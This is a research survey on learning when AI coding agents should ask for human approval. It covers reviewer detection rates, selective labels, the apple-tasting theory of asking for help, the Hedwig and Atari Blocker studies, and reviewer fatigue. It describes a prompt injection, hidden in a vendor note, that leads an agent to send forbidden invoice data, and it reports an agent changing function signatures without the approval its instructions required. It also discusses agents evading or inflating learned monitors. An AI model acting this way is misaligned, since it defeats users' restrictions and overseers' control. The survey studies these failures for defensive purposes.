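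Finally, these limits assume that all harm appears in the record. A leaked password may cause no visible trouble for months, and people may never trace it to the agent. If only one in five harmful actions would be detected, the upper limit on the harm rate after 300 clean actions rises from 1% to 5%. The same adjustment applies when the record contains only a reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the upper limit after 300 approvals without a refusal is about 7.4%.

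### Broad types and forbidden combinations

A long record for a broad action type may contain very little evidence about the most dangerous action in it. Suppose an agent has run 3,000 git commands without harm, and three of them were forced pushes. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is 0.1% for git commands as a whole, but 63% for forced pushes alone, because there were only three trials. If forced pushes later make up 5% of the agent's git commands, the next 10,000 commands will include 500 of them. At the 63% limit, 316 of those would do harm, whereas the expected number of harmful commands based on the limit for the whole type would be at most 10.

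Splitting the type shows where evidence is missing but does not supply it. If a record of 3,000 clean edits covers ten folders equally, each folder has 300 edits and an upper limit of 1%, ten times the limit for the whole record. Ou's kernel applies evidence from each folder to the others, but only by assuming that the folders are alike. That assumption may be wrong if one folder holds the payment code, and clean edits in the other folders cannot test it.

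Narrow types do not help when the harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, but the transfer breaks the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, which is evident from the proposed action itself, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient.

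A rule that scores only the proposed step must give the harmless and forbidden transfers the same score. If 10 of 1,000 transfers to the auditor contain raw rows, the rule either allows all 1,000 or requires approval for all 1,000. Including the session history in the input, as Ou does, makes it possible to tell them apart, but there are too many possible histories to learn one by one. An agent with 20 action types can combine them into 400 sequences of two steps, 8,000 of three and about 10 trillion of ten. The model would have to identify which earlier steps matter.

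Human reviewers have trouble with these cases too, so their approvals are poor training data. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a stated restriction. Participants approved 55% of the forbidden requests when a conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action, 32.5% when they saw a full chronological log, and 24.2% when an interface presented the same facts as a statement of the combined effect. The benefit of the combined statement over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either the log or the combined statement. Each interface had only 20 participants, all unpaid, and forbidden requests would be much rarer in real use than in the study.

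The researchers also built a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which sources and compares the result with the user's written restriction. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations in test cases, but only 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. They then had the system block any action that the monitor flagged or could not assess. For one agent, this reduced the runs with unauthorized effects from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 of 120 to 100. The monitor depends on a complete record of events, and it detected only 51 of the 80 violations when part of that record was missing. It does not learn from approvals, so approving a hundred transfers to the auditor does not weaken the restriction on the next one.

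### What careless approvals do to the record

Suppose a reviewer answers 10,000 prompts about one action type, and 1% of the proposed actions are harmful. The reviewer refuses 13.6% of the harmful ones (the detection rate in Anthropic's test) and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Harmful actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 13.6 | 198 | 211.6 |
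| Approved | 86.4 | 9,702 | 9,788.4 |

The approval rate is 97.9%. If this type of action had included no harmful ones, the same reviewer would have approved 98.0%. The difference of about 0.12 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of 0.14 points for a sample of this size. A rule with a 95% approval threshold would auto-approve the type in both cases.

An imitator that reproduced all of the reviewer's decisions would approve about 86% of the harmful actions. A system that applies a threshold, such as 0.95, to predicted approval can do worse. If its features do not distinguish the harmful actions from the safe ones, every action scores about 0.979 and all 100 harmful ones go ahead. If its features do distinguish them, the harmful actions score 0.864 and go to the reviewer, who approves 86 of them.

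The individual verdicts are also weak evidence. Before the reviewer answers, an action has a 1% chance of being harmful. After an approval, the chance is 86.4/9,788.4, or 0.88%. After a refusal, it is only 6.4%, because most refused actions are safe. If the reviewer overlooks the same danger every time, more approvals of that action do not lower the probability further.

More data of the same kind makes the estimate of the approval rate more precise, but the same rate can occur with very different amounts of harm. Each row below has an approval rate of 97.9%.

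| Harmful share of proposed actions | Detection rate | Safe actions refused | Harmful actions approved per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 2.12% | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | 1.13% | 0 |
| 1% | 13.6% | 2.00% | 86 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 1.51% | 432 |
| 15.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 1,344 |

A million decisions would be enough to estimate the approval rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but not to determine which row is true.

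Statisticians can correct for noisy labels if they know how often each kind of error occurs. Let r be the overall refusal rate, d the detection rate and f the share of safe actions that the reviewer refuses. The harmful share, h, is then

h = (r − f) / (d − f)

With the example's figures, this is (0.02116 − 0.02) / (0.136 − 0.02), which correctly gives 1%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the designer believes the reviewer refuses 1.9% of safe actions instead of 2%, the estimate rises to 1.85%, and at 2.1% it falls to 0.14%. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take the reviewer's verdicts on nearly 80,000 actions already known to be safe.

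Measuring d requires harmful test cases with known answers, and the result may not hold for other kinds of harm, because a reviewer who catches an obvious deletion command may miss a subtle change to the password check. Even when both rates are known, the formula estimates only how many actions are harmful, not which ones. To identify them, the system needs features that correlate with harm and some trustworthy labels that don't come from the reviewer's routine answers, such as labels from a careful audit of a small sample.

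### Missing verdicts and missing outcomes

Even when the reviewer is careful, the record has gaps, because the system's own choices determine what it can learn. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a similar difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that person. Judges don't release defendants at random, so an algorithm's performance on those released may be a poor guide to its performance on all defendants.

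One-sided feedback leaves some verdicts out of an approval system's record, and the record also doesn't show what refused actions would have done. A needless refusal can therefore remain recorded as correct, and a false allow as a success.

Missing context makes an approval history harder to interpret. A developer may approve deleting a folder because she knows it is a spare copy. If the record omits that fact, the model may learn that she tolerates deletions in general. Once it auto-approves them, she no longer gets the prompt that would let her correct it.

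De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. Reweighting, for example, can count each answer ten times if a system asks about one edit in ten, but it fails for any type of edit the system never asks about, because there are no answers to count.

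One proposal is to fill some of the gaps with the decisions of experts who consistently agree. A model can then learn what the experts appear to know, if they agree because of their expertise. This is often doubtful for approval prompts, because people who approve requests without reviewing them also agree consistently.

Learning theorists study a related problem called apple tasting. The name suggests a person sorting apples who can only tell whether one is good by biting into it. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, introduced a version of online learning in which the learner accepts or rejects each item. *Apple Tasting* (2024) specifies that the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. In an approval system, prompting the user is the equivalent of biting the apple. A needless prompt takes some of the user's attention but always produces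 an answer, while a false allow produces none.

Theory shows that learning from one-sided feedback is still possible but much slower. The Littlestone dimension L of a class of rules measures how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when every true label is revealed and some rule in the class fits them all. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves a bound on mistakes under one-sided feedback of order √(L × T × log T) over T decisions, and shows that some classes allow nothing better. For L = 10 and T = 10,000, the best learner makes at most 10 mistakes with full feedback, while the one-sided bound is about 960, ignoring the constant factor. Mistakes become a smaller share of decisions as T grows. *Apple Tasting* extends the theory to cases where no rule fits the labels perfectly, so occasional inconsistent answers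 do not make learning impossible. But these results count every mistake equally, however much harm it does.

The usual way to address one-sided feedback is to keep asking about a random share of the actions that would otherwise be approved automatically. In the example week, the count rule auto-approved 170 of 200 actions. The table shows how much extra review it takes to ask about some of these, and how many unwanted actions go ahead on average before one comes up for review.

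| Share re-asked | Extra prompts per week | Cut in prompts | Unwanted actions before the first refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 85% | No limit |
| 1% | 1.7 | 84% | 99 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 81% | 19 |
| 10% | 17 | 77% | 9 |
| 20% | 34 | 68% | 4 |

The last column assumes a reviewer who catches every unwanted action they check, and its values do not depend on how common those actions are. If the person would refuse one edit in 50, checking 5% of edits produces the first refusal after an average of 1,000 edits, by which time about 19 unwanted edits have gone ahead. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the unwanted edits they check, that number rises to 146.

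Randomly re-asking about 5% of routine actions is worthwhile. It adds between one and two prompts a day, gives the system an unbiased sample of current verdicts, and prevents the failure in Ou's simulation, in which the system never re-checked regions it considered settled. However, seven weeks of checks produce only about 60 answers. If all of them are approvals, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the refusal rate. Re-asking at this rate doesn't protect against irreversible actions, because a system that wrongly deletes databases would delete 19 on average before a check caught the mistake. The system could re-ask more often about more damaging types of action, but where one failure is unacceptable, it has to ask every time.

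### Learning when to ask for help

Random checks allow some mistakes in order to learn from them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can learn without accepting catastrophic mistakes. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action she would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus its own.

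The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps with a question to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This is stricter than the usual goal in online learning, where the average regret per step should approach zero but the total may keep rising. A low average is not enough here because a single catastrophe ends the run.

In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

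Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections remain unexplored, so the agent chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. In the proof's construction, with its scale constant set to 1, the chance that a wrong choice causes a catastrophe is at most 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. Because the agent takes this small risk so many times, its chance of surviving all million steps is only about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

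The positive result requires a mentor whose behaviour is learnable. Her policy must belong to a known class that a learner could master if no mistake were fatal, for example one with a finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but it asks in two situations:

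- It asks at random with a small probability, even when the input is familiar.
- It asks whenever the nearest earlier input on which the mentor demonstrated the proposed action is too far away.

The random questions limit how often the agent errs. The distance check lets the agent act alone only near cases where the mentor has shown the same action, which limits how bad each error can be. With suitable settings, both the regret and the share of questions go to zero. A learned approval threshold can use the same distance check by treating unfamiliarity as a reason to ask, even when the predicted approval is high. The uncertainty term in Ou's model has a similar effect.

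*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions cannot be undone. It gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trial has no safe way to find out which is which, but a mentor can show it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

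The guarantee strengthens very slowly as the number of steps, T, grows. With n features describing each input, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and other factors, that is about 3% after a million steps with one feature. With 13 features, the number Hedwig uses, it is 61%, and halving it would take about 268 million times as many steps. The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at nearly the same pace. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theory does not guarantee that. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that a set of examples collected in advance could improve the bounds significantly. A carefully reviewed approval history might serve that purpose.

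Both results also assume that the mentor's choice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. A distance based only on text would violate this assumption by placing ordinary and forced pushes close together, and it would cause the same error in Ou's kernel. A suitable description would place them far apart. The agent does not need the whole description, but it must measure distances correctly, and the 2025 paper calls this kind of detection a major open problem. The agent must also observe everything relevant. In the invoice example, the forbidden transfer would look familiar if the input omitted the file's origin.

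The theory's most important assumption for approval systems is a competent mentor with one fixed policy, so it does not cover a reviewer whose attention fades over hundreds of prompts. It also measures the agent's regret only against that mentor. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 would be catastrophic, and the reviewer acting as mentor misses 86.4% of such actions. Over 10,000 actions, the reviewer has about a 58% chance of letting at least one catastrophe through. An agent that matched this reviewer exactly would have zero regret and the same 58% chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

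## Simulations and prototypes that learn when to ask

Worst-case bounds do not show how a learned rule performs on ordinary work. Most tests so far use simulated people because, as Ou notes, no public dataset records one person's approvals and denials over the course of a project. The closest is R-Judge, a collection of agent sessions that people labelled safe or unsafe, but its labels are one-off judgements rather than one person's decisions over time. One advantage of a simulation over a real record is that the researcher knows what the simulated person would have answered about every action, including those the system never asked about, and can therefore count the false allows.

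### A simulated supervisor whose tolerance shifts

Ou built a small artificial world with 18 agent tools, eight sensitivity levels for the resource a tool acts on, and seven task contexts, giving 1,008 combinations. Each tool has four risk attributes: whether its effects can be undone, how sensitive it is, how much it can affect, and whether its arguments are destructive. The simulated supervisor finds some actions more acceptable than others, grows more tolerant as trust builds, and abruptly becomes stricter at step 750. A separate rule vetoes irreversible, sensitive actions while trust is low. The Gaussian process receives the risk attributes as input but has to infer the veto and the shift from approvals and denials.

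Ou made six runs of 1,500 decisions each. The first 560 decisions were for learning. The next 490 were a validation phase, which Ou used to tune the two thresholds under a cap on false allows. For the last 450, the thresholds stayed frozen while the model continued to learn.

In the validation phase, the system allowed or blocked 68% of actions itself, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. Its false-allow rate was 2.4%. Ou compared it with a baseline that learned about each tool separately, with no kernel to carry evidence between tools. The baseline decided every action itself and was right only 68.8% of the time, but its false-allow rate was similar, at 2.7%.

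If both false-allow rates are shares of the automatic decisions, the baseline's other errors must have been wrongful blocks, where it stopped actions the supervisor would have approved. Here are the same percentages as average counts for the 490 validation steps.

| | Questions asked | Automatic decisions | False allows | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 155 | 335 | 8 | 1 |
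| Separate learning for each tool | 0 | 490 | 13 | 140 |

On this reading, the kernel mainly prevented needless refusals. Ou also calls the Gaussian process safer, but a difference of 0.3 percentage points can't support that when each rate has a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points across runs. If the baseline had to meet the same cap on false allows, its poor estimate of the supervisor's tolerance may have forced it to block a great deal.

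The Gaussian process made one false allow for about every 42 automatic decisions. If the reviewer always answers correctly, that trade is worthwhile only if a false allow costs less than $21, the price of 42 prompts at the earlier $0.50 each. In the test phase, the rate fell to 0.3%, or about one in 330. The test figure is better evidence because the thresholds were already fixed. But the test phase began 300 steps after the supervisor's tolerance shifted, so the system had had time to recover. The validation average includes the shift but doesn't separate out the false allows that came just after it.

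Ou's main result is that the system asked 508 questions over the validation and test phases, 46% fewer than the 940 asked by a system that always asks. But the published ask shares of 31.6% and 35.6% imply only about 315 questions, and Ou does not explain the difference. These counts also leave out the 560-step learning phase, in which the system asks heavily by design. If it asked at every one of those steps, the cut over the whole run would be 29%. Ou expected such a system to eventually send 10–15% of actions to the person, but at the end of this simulation it was still sending more than twice that share.

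The clearest success was on an action the system had never asked about, writing a file to a test directory. The Gaussian process decided it correctly 98.7% of the time by extrapolating from similar tools and targets. The baseline averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is what six runs produce if it is always right in four and always wrong in two. The result covers only one action, and the kernel could compare actions by the risk attributes that describe the simulated world, whereas a designer working with a real developer has to guess which properties matter to her.

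The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the decisions. The predictions differed from the true approval probability by about 19 percentage points on average, and Ou reports that the model was underconfident about actions unlike those in its record. Thresholds tuned on results can still work with such predictions, but a threshold calculated from costs, such as 0.975, relies on the assumption, false here, that a score of 0.975 means a 97.5% chance of approval.

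### Why the ask band learned no faster

Ou tested whether a system learns more from each answer if it asks only where it is unsure. Two learners asked the same number of questions, one inside the ask band and the other at random. The learner that asked at random then placed 78.4% of actions on the correct side of the boundary, compared with 76.5% for the one that asked inside the band. Ou repeated the comparison over five runs, with and without the abrupt shift.

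| Supervisor | Asking in the band | Asking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance stays the same | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| Tolerance shifts at step 750 | 75.8% | 76.2% |

The differences are small and vary between runs, so random questions may not be better, but there is no sign that questions in the band are more useful. Ou's explanation is that once the model grows confident about a region, the region leaves the band and the system never checks it again, so it misses both changes of mind and early mistakes. Missed early mistakes matter even when the supervisor is perfectly consistent over time, which fits the larger gap in the first row. The system also keeps asking about actions that the supervisor approves about half the time, because they stay in the band however often it asks.

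Researchers working on changing data streams had already met this problem. In *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014) warned that querying only the most uncertain cases can miss changes far from the boundary, and they added randomization to their querying strategies. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) describes this remedy as requesting labels mostly for cases close to the boundary and occasionally for distant ones. The earlier recommendation to re-ask for approval on a random sample of about 5% of routine actions applies the same idea.

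Ou suggests choosing questions by how much information their answers are expected to provide, while allowing for old evidence going out of date. This may help, but it depends on how well a model can estimate information gain, and a test on a related task gives some reason for doubt. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tried a gate that let customer-service agents ask a clarifying question only if its estimated information gain exceeded a threshold. The agents earned slightly less reward than with no limit (47.4 points against 49.4) and used slightly more of the simulated users' attention.

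### Hedwig, a working coding agent

Shukla and colleagues presented Hedwig as a conference demonstration in May 2026. It is a complete coding agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that edits real files and runs tests, whereas the gateway was only simulated. In the survey that informed its design, 12 of the 21 engineers feared losing their understanding of the code and ten feared security holes, and an agent that asks less often could increase both risks.

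Hedwig learns in two separate ways. The first is the logistic regression, whose 13 features include the size of a change, how much other code it could affect, how risky that type of change is, earlier approvals and denials, past test failures and the model's stated confidence. Hedwig saves separate weights for each repository, so approvals in a hobby project don't loosen the rule in a client's code. The second is a store of written corrections and instructions. Hedwig adds the relevant ones to the agent's prompt but never gives the language model the scores or weights.

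Hedwig checks its hard constraints before it uses the score. If the developer types a rule against writing to the production configuration folder, Hedwig shows her its interpretation, then turns the rule into a constraint that the program enforces whatever the score is. Revoking trust in one topic, such as the public programming interface (API), leaves the rest of the record intact.

The demonstration follows a developer through two related tasks. Hedwig checked in four times in the first session and three times in the second. The language model itself had raised the extra check-in, about how to design a function, and a stored instruction had settled that question by the second session. Hedwig's own rules and thresholds triggered three check-ins in each session, so the learned threshold did not reduce the number of check-ins in this example.

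Hedwig acts first and flags later across a wide band of scores, from 0.20 to 0.90. If the score is an accurate probability of approval, the developer would have refused nearly four in five of the actions at the bottom of that band. Suppose a needless check-in takes two seconds, as Shukla and colleagues estimate, and a prompt always gets a correct answer. A boundary at 0.20 then minimizes the total time lost only if an unwanted action takes about 2.5 seconds to put right, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Reverting a flagged edit might take close to that if the developer notices it at once. Actions that delete data or have effects beyond the machine would take longer, and Hedwig does not yet use reversibility as a risk signal. Its separate checks on structural changes and plans therefore provide protection that the wide band does not.

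### What Hedwig's evaluation measured

Shukla and colleagues tested whether different approval histories lead to different behaviour. They wrote 20 synthetic decisions each for a cautious developer, who refuses every change to the API, data model or configuration and approves tests and documentation, and a permissive developer, who approves 19 of 20 changes. They replayed each set three times to train the classifier, then had Hedwig complete two small backend tasks with 11 write operations in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with the developer's preferences in an instruction file, and once with no file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the preferences and judged which operations needed a check-in.

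| Agent and developer | Check-ins | Required by the judge | Required and made | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Code, cautious file | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code, permissive file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code, no file | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Hedwig made all four required check-ins for the cautious developer. Claude Code, working from an instruction file, made two and changed two function signatures without asking, even though the file required approval. Claude Code did better for the permissive developer, because Hedwig asked four questions that the judge considered unnecessary.

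The samples are tiny. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition once and call the evaluation illustrative. If six successful check-ins fell at random among the two agents' eight chances under the cautious developer, they would split four to two in either direction 43% of the time. Replaying 20 decisions three times gives the classifier 60 updates but adds no evidence, because a real history of 60 decisions would contain exceptions and changes of mind that the repeated 20 do not.

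More fundamentally, learning may explain little of the result. The four check-ins the judge required concerned two new public functions and two changed signatures. Hedwig is designed to keep asking about structural changes to the API even when the developer has a permissive record, so a fixed rule could have produced all four. A simple count of approvals could also explain the difference between six check-ins and four. Any history with at least 90% approvals switches on a preference for fewer check-ins and lets Hedwig skip some questions about low-risk plans. This rule works alongside the classifier, and the test didn't separate their effects.

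The comparison with Claude Code is also narrow. Shukla and colleagues counted only the questions the agent raised itself and excluded Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, because these appear whatever the developer's preferences are. In a mode that asks before edits, a developer would still have seen the two signature changes. The test therefore compares Hedwig with how reliably an agent follows written instructions, and on that question it supports enforcing important rules outside the language model.

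The judge is the other weak point. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that a different model or rubric might have picked different operations. *Ask Less, Ask Better* still used simulated users but improved on this by comparing its automatic raters with people. It tested eight models on 382 customer-service tasks, three times each. The model that classified the agents' requests matched human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two human annotators matched each other. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with the automated cost score 75% of the time about which took more effort. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward. The limits applied to clarifying questions but not to mandatory confirmations, which are the study's closest equivalent to an approval prompt.

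### A weight that moves the wrong way

Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on three synthetic developers to show that it adapts to individuals, and reported how far four of the weights moved from their starting values. They define a positive shift as a stronger push toward auto-approval.

| Feature | Cautious | Permissive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiness of the type of change | +0.24 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
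| Model's stated confidence | +0.27 | +0.81 | +0.49 |
| Security-sensitive files | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Earlier denials | −0.27 | −0.83 | −0.50 |

The first row looks wrong. The weight on riskiness moves toward auto-approval for the cautious developer, who refuses risky changes, and toward asking for the permissive developer.

The update rule for logistic regression makes this hard to explain away. Shukla and colleagues standardized the features, so a risky change should have a positive value and a safe one a negative value. The cautious developer refuses risky changes and approves safe ones, and both decisions then lower the weight. Other features can't reverse the direction, because each update to a weight depends only on the prediction error and the value of that weight's feature.

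The most likely explanation is a sign error in the table or a feature coded in the opposite direction. In their walkthrough, Shukla and colleagues describe a +0.13 shift on the same feature as penalizing risky changes, so they evidently read a positive number there as stricter. If the stated convention is correct, however, Hedwig would become more willing to make risky changes as the developer refused them. Until someone resolves this, readers cannot use the table to establish that the learning works.

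The second row shows that Hedwig learned to give more weight to the agent's own stated confidence for all three developers, and this was among the largest shifts for the permissive one. This raises a different concern, because an agent that overstates its confidence would then prompt fewer questions to the developer. The classifier's only feedback is whether the developer approved, so it cannot directly learn that the confidence was misplaced if she approved the change anyway.

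### An earlier test in Atari games

The idea of training a system to take over a person's interventions is older than coding agents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They wanted the program to learn three Atari games without ever making a move that a human overseer considered catastrophic.

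Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about four and a half hours, an overseer watched a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic move before it happened and substituted a safe one. The system recorded each situation, the proposed move and whether the overseer blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate those decisions, then permanently replaced the overseer while the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues chose the Blocker's threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it meant blocking some harmless moves. They describe starting with a very strict threshold and relaxing it only until the program could learn the game.

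In Pong, the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. Without oversight, the program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, it caused none in either and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other programs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

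Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the Blocker's power to stop moves and relying on large penalties. The program learned to avoid most catastrophes but never all, because it gradually forgot how bad they were and had to cause another to relearn it. A long clean record under supervision did not mean the supervision had become unnecessary.

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, dying on the first level, can happen in many ways, and dying at a particular moment lets the player repeat the level and collect more points. An early Blocker kept deaths low for about 16 million frames. The program then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position presumably unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. A coding agent under pressure to finish tasks could likewise find actions that a learned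 approval rule scores highly because the rule's training data contains no refusals of similar actions.

The repair is the closest these studies come to evidence about bad approval data. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for a program with no oversight. A few mistaken verdicts by attentive overseers had made the Blocker's death rate about 20 times higher. The corrections were quick because anyone who looks at a frame again can see whether the character is about to die, but looking again at an approved package install may reveal much less.

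### How much human labour it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per decision, ρ is the number of situations seen for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about four and a half hours. The labour was that low because the untrained program kept attempting the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such a program would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching to collect the same 120 examples.

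Training a learned overseer therefore takes more human work when the agent is safer. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, the developer takes two seconds per prompt and always recognizes harm, and the model again needs 120 examples of harmful actions. She would have to answer 1.2 million prompts. That is about 670 hours of work, spread over 115 years if she answers 200 prompts a week.

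Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce one of the terms. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combined the human overseer with model-based learning, in which a program predicts what its actions will do. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reduced ρ by sometimes starting the program near the hazard and by hiding the penalties that would have taught it to stay away. Labelling then took about three hours for two simulated control tasks and five for a third. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, because the only hazard was a visible obstacle. The paper also suggests using existing logs that contain catastrophes, which for coding agents would mean incident reports or constructed test cases.

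Robotics researchers have gone further in automating the decision to intervene. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to hand control back, and it continues to learn with the robot. A person can still take over as a final safeguard. Saunders's Blocker had no human backup once training ended, which is why the new Road Runner trick could go on for so long.

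### Approvers who never tire

The simulated supervisor in Ou's study changes its preferences at step 750 and varies its answers randomly, but it doesn't become less careful as it answers more questions. Hedwig's synthetic developers follow their written rules just as consistently. Such tests can show whether a method recovers a person's preferences from sincere answers and how many questions that takes. They can't measure how much rubber-stamp approvals would corrupt the result, because the simulated people never give any.

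Ou knows that real approvers behave differently. In his February 2026 post *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, he describes human approval of every tool call as solved in theory but not in practice.

Other simulations do include a reviewer who tires. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumed a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, called the capacity. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. The system scored 125 hand-labelled agent actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to this reviewer. With a capacity of 25 prompts, the safest setting sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% for review and let 22% of the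 dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 39% through.

Those levels are high because Turan chose mostly difficult actions and the risk scores were poor. As Turan states, the best setting falls below full review because of the assumed fatigue curve, so this result is not a finding about people. The simulation still quantifies the lost attention that the earlier cost rule leaves out. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) uses fatigue curves based on psychological research and trains a system that considers the person's accumulated workload when deciding whether to hand over a case. The system outperformed methods that assume constant human performance, including with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data.

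Turan's system does not learn from the reviewer's answers, and Ou's learner never receives answers from a tired reviewer. A simple calculation shows what could happen if a system did learn from a tired reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has Turan's fatigue curve and a capacity of 25, and she answers 125 prompts about one action type. One action in ten is harmful, the harmful actions are spread evenly through the day, and she never refuses a safe one. If she stayed fresh, her approval rate would be 90%, and a rule that auto-approves above 95% would keep prompting her. Because she tires, she catches only about 49% of the harmful actions. Her approval rate rises to just over 95%, so the rule starts to auto-approve every action of this type, including the harmful ones.

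Fewer prompts would then let her recover and review other types more carefully, so safety could improve or worsen overall. A simulation could calculate the net effect for any assumed curve. It would have to score the learned rule against the true harm of each action, because the rule's agreement with the reviewer would rise as both came to make the same mistakes.

Developers of deployed systems face the same measurement problem but have no known truth to check against. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording approvals, modifications and outcomes separately for each type of action. If more proposals go through unmodified while more changes have to be rolled back, that counts against giving the agent more autonomy. The guide also traces a 95% approval bar to a practitioner's article that gives no measurements to support it. Turan proposes fitting the fatigue curve to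 the decisions of real reviewers, which would give it better empirical support.

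## Studies that predict people's decisions from their past decisions

Prediction studies test how well a model can anticipate the decisions of real people, who change their minds, misread requests and disagree with one another. Researchers can't control this inconsistency as they can with a simulated approver. They train the model on some of the decisions and count how often its predictions match the rest, which it has not seen.

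Accuracy alone can make a poor model look good. In the example week, the developer approved 196 of 200 prompts. A rule that always predicted approval would have been 98% accurate, but it would have let through all four actions she refused. It therefore helps to know a model's false-allow rate, which is the share of refused requests it would have granted, and its coverage, which is the share of decisions it makes itself instead of passing them to the person.

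If researchers split the data at random, the model may use later decisions to predict earlier ones, which a deployed system can never do. No public dataset follows one developer's approvals through a project, so the evidence comes from other kinds of decisions: sharing personal data with an assistant, letting phone apps read locations or messages, and dismissing warnings in hospital software.

### Sharing personal data with an assistant

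Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States through an online survey platform and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. In each of 20 scenarios, the assistant asked to use certain personal data, and the participant chose one of four answers for each piece: always share, share but ask me next time, refuse but ask me next time, or never share. In five of the scenarios, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

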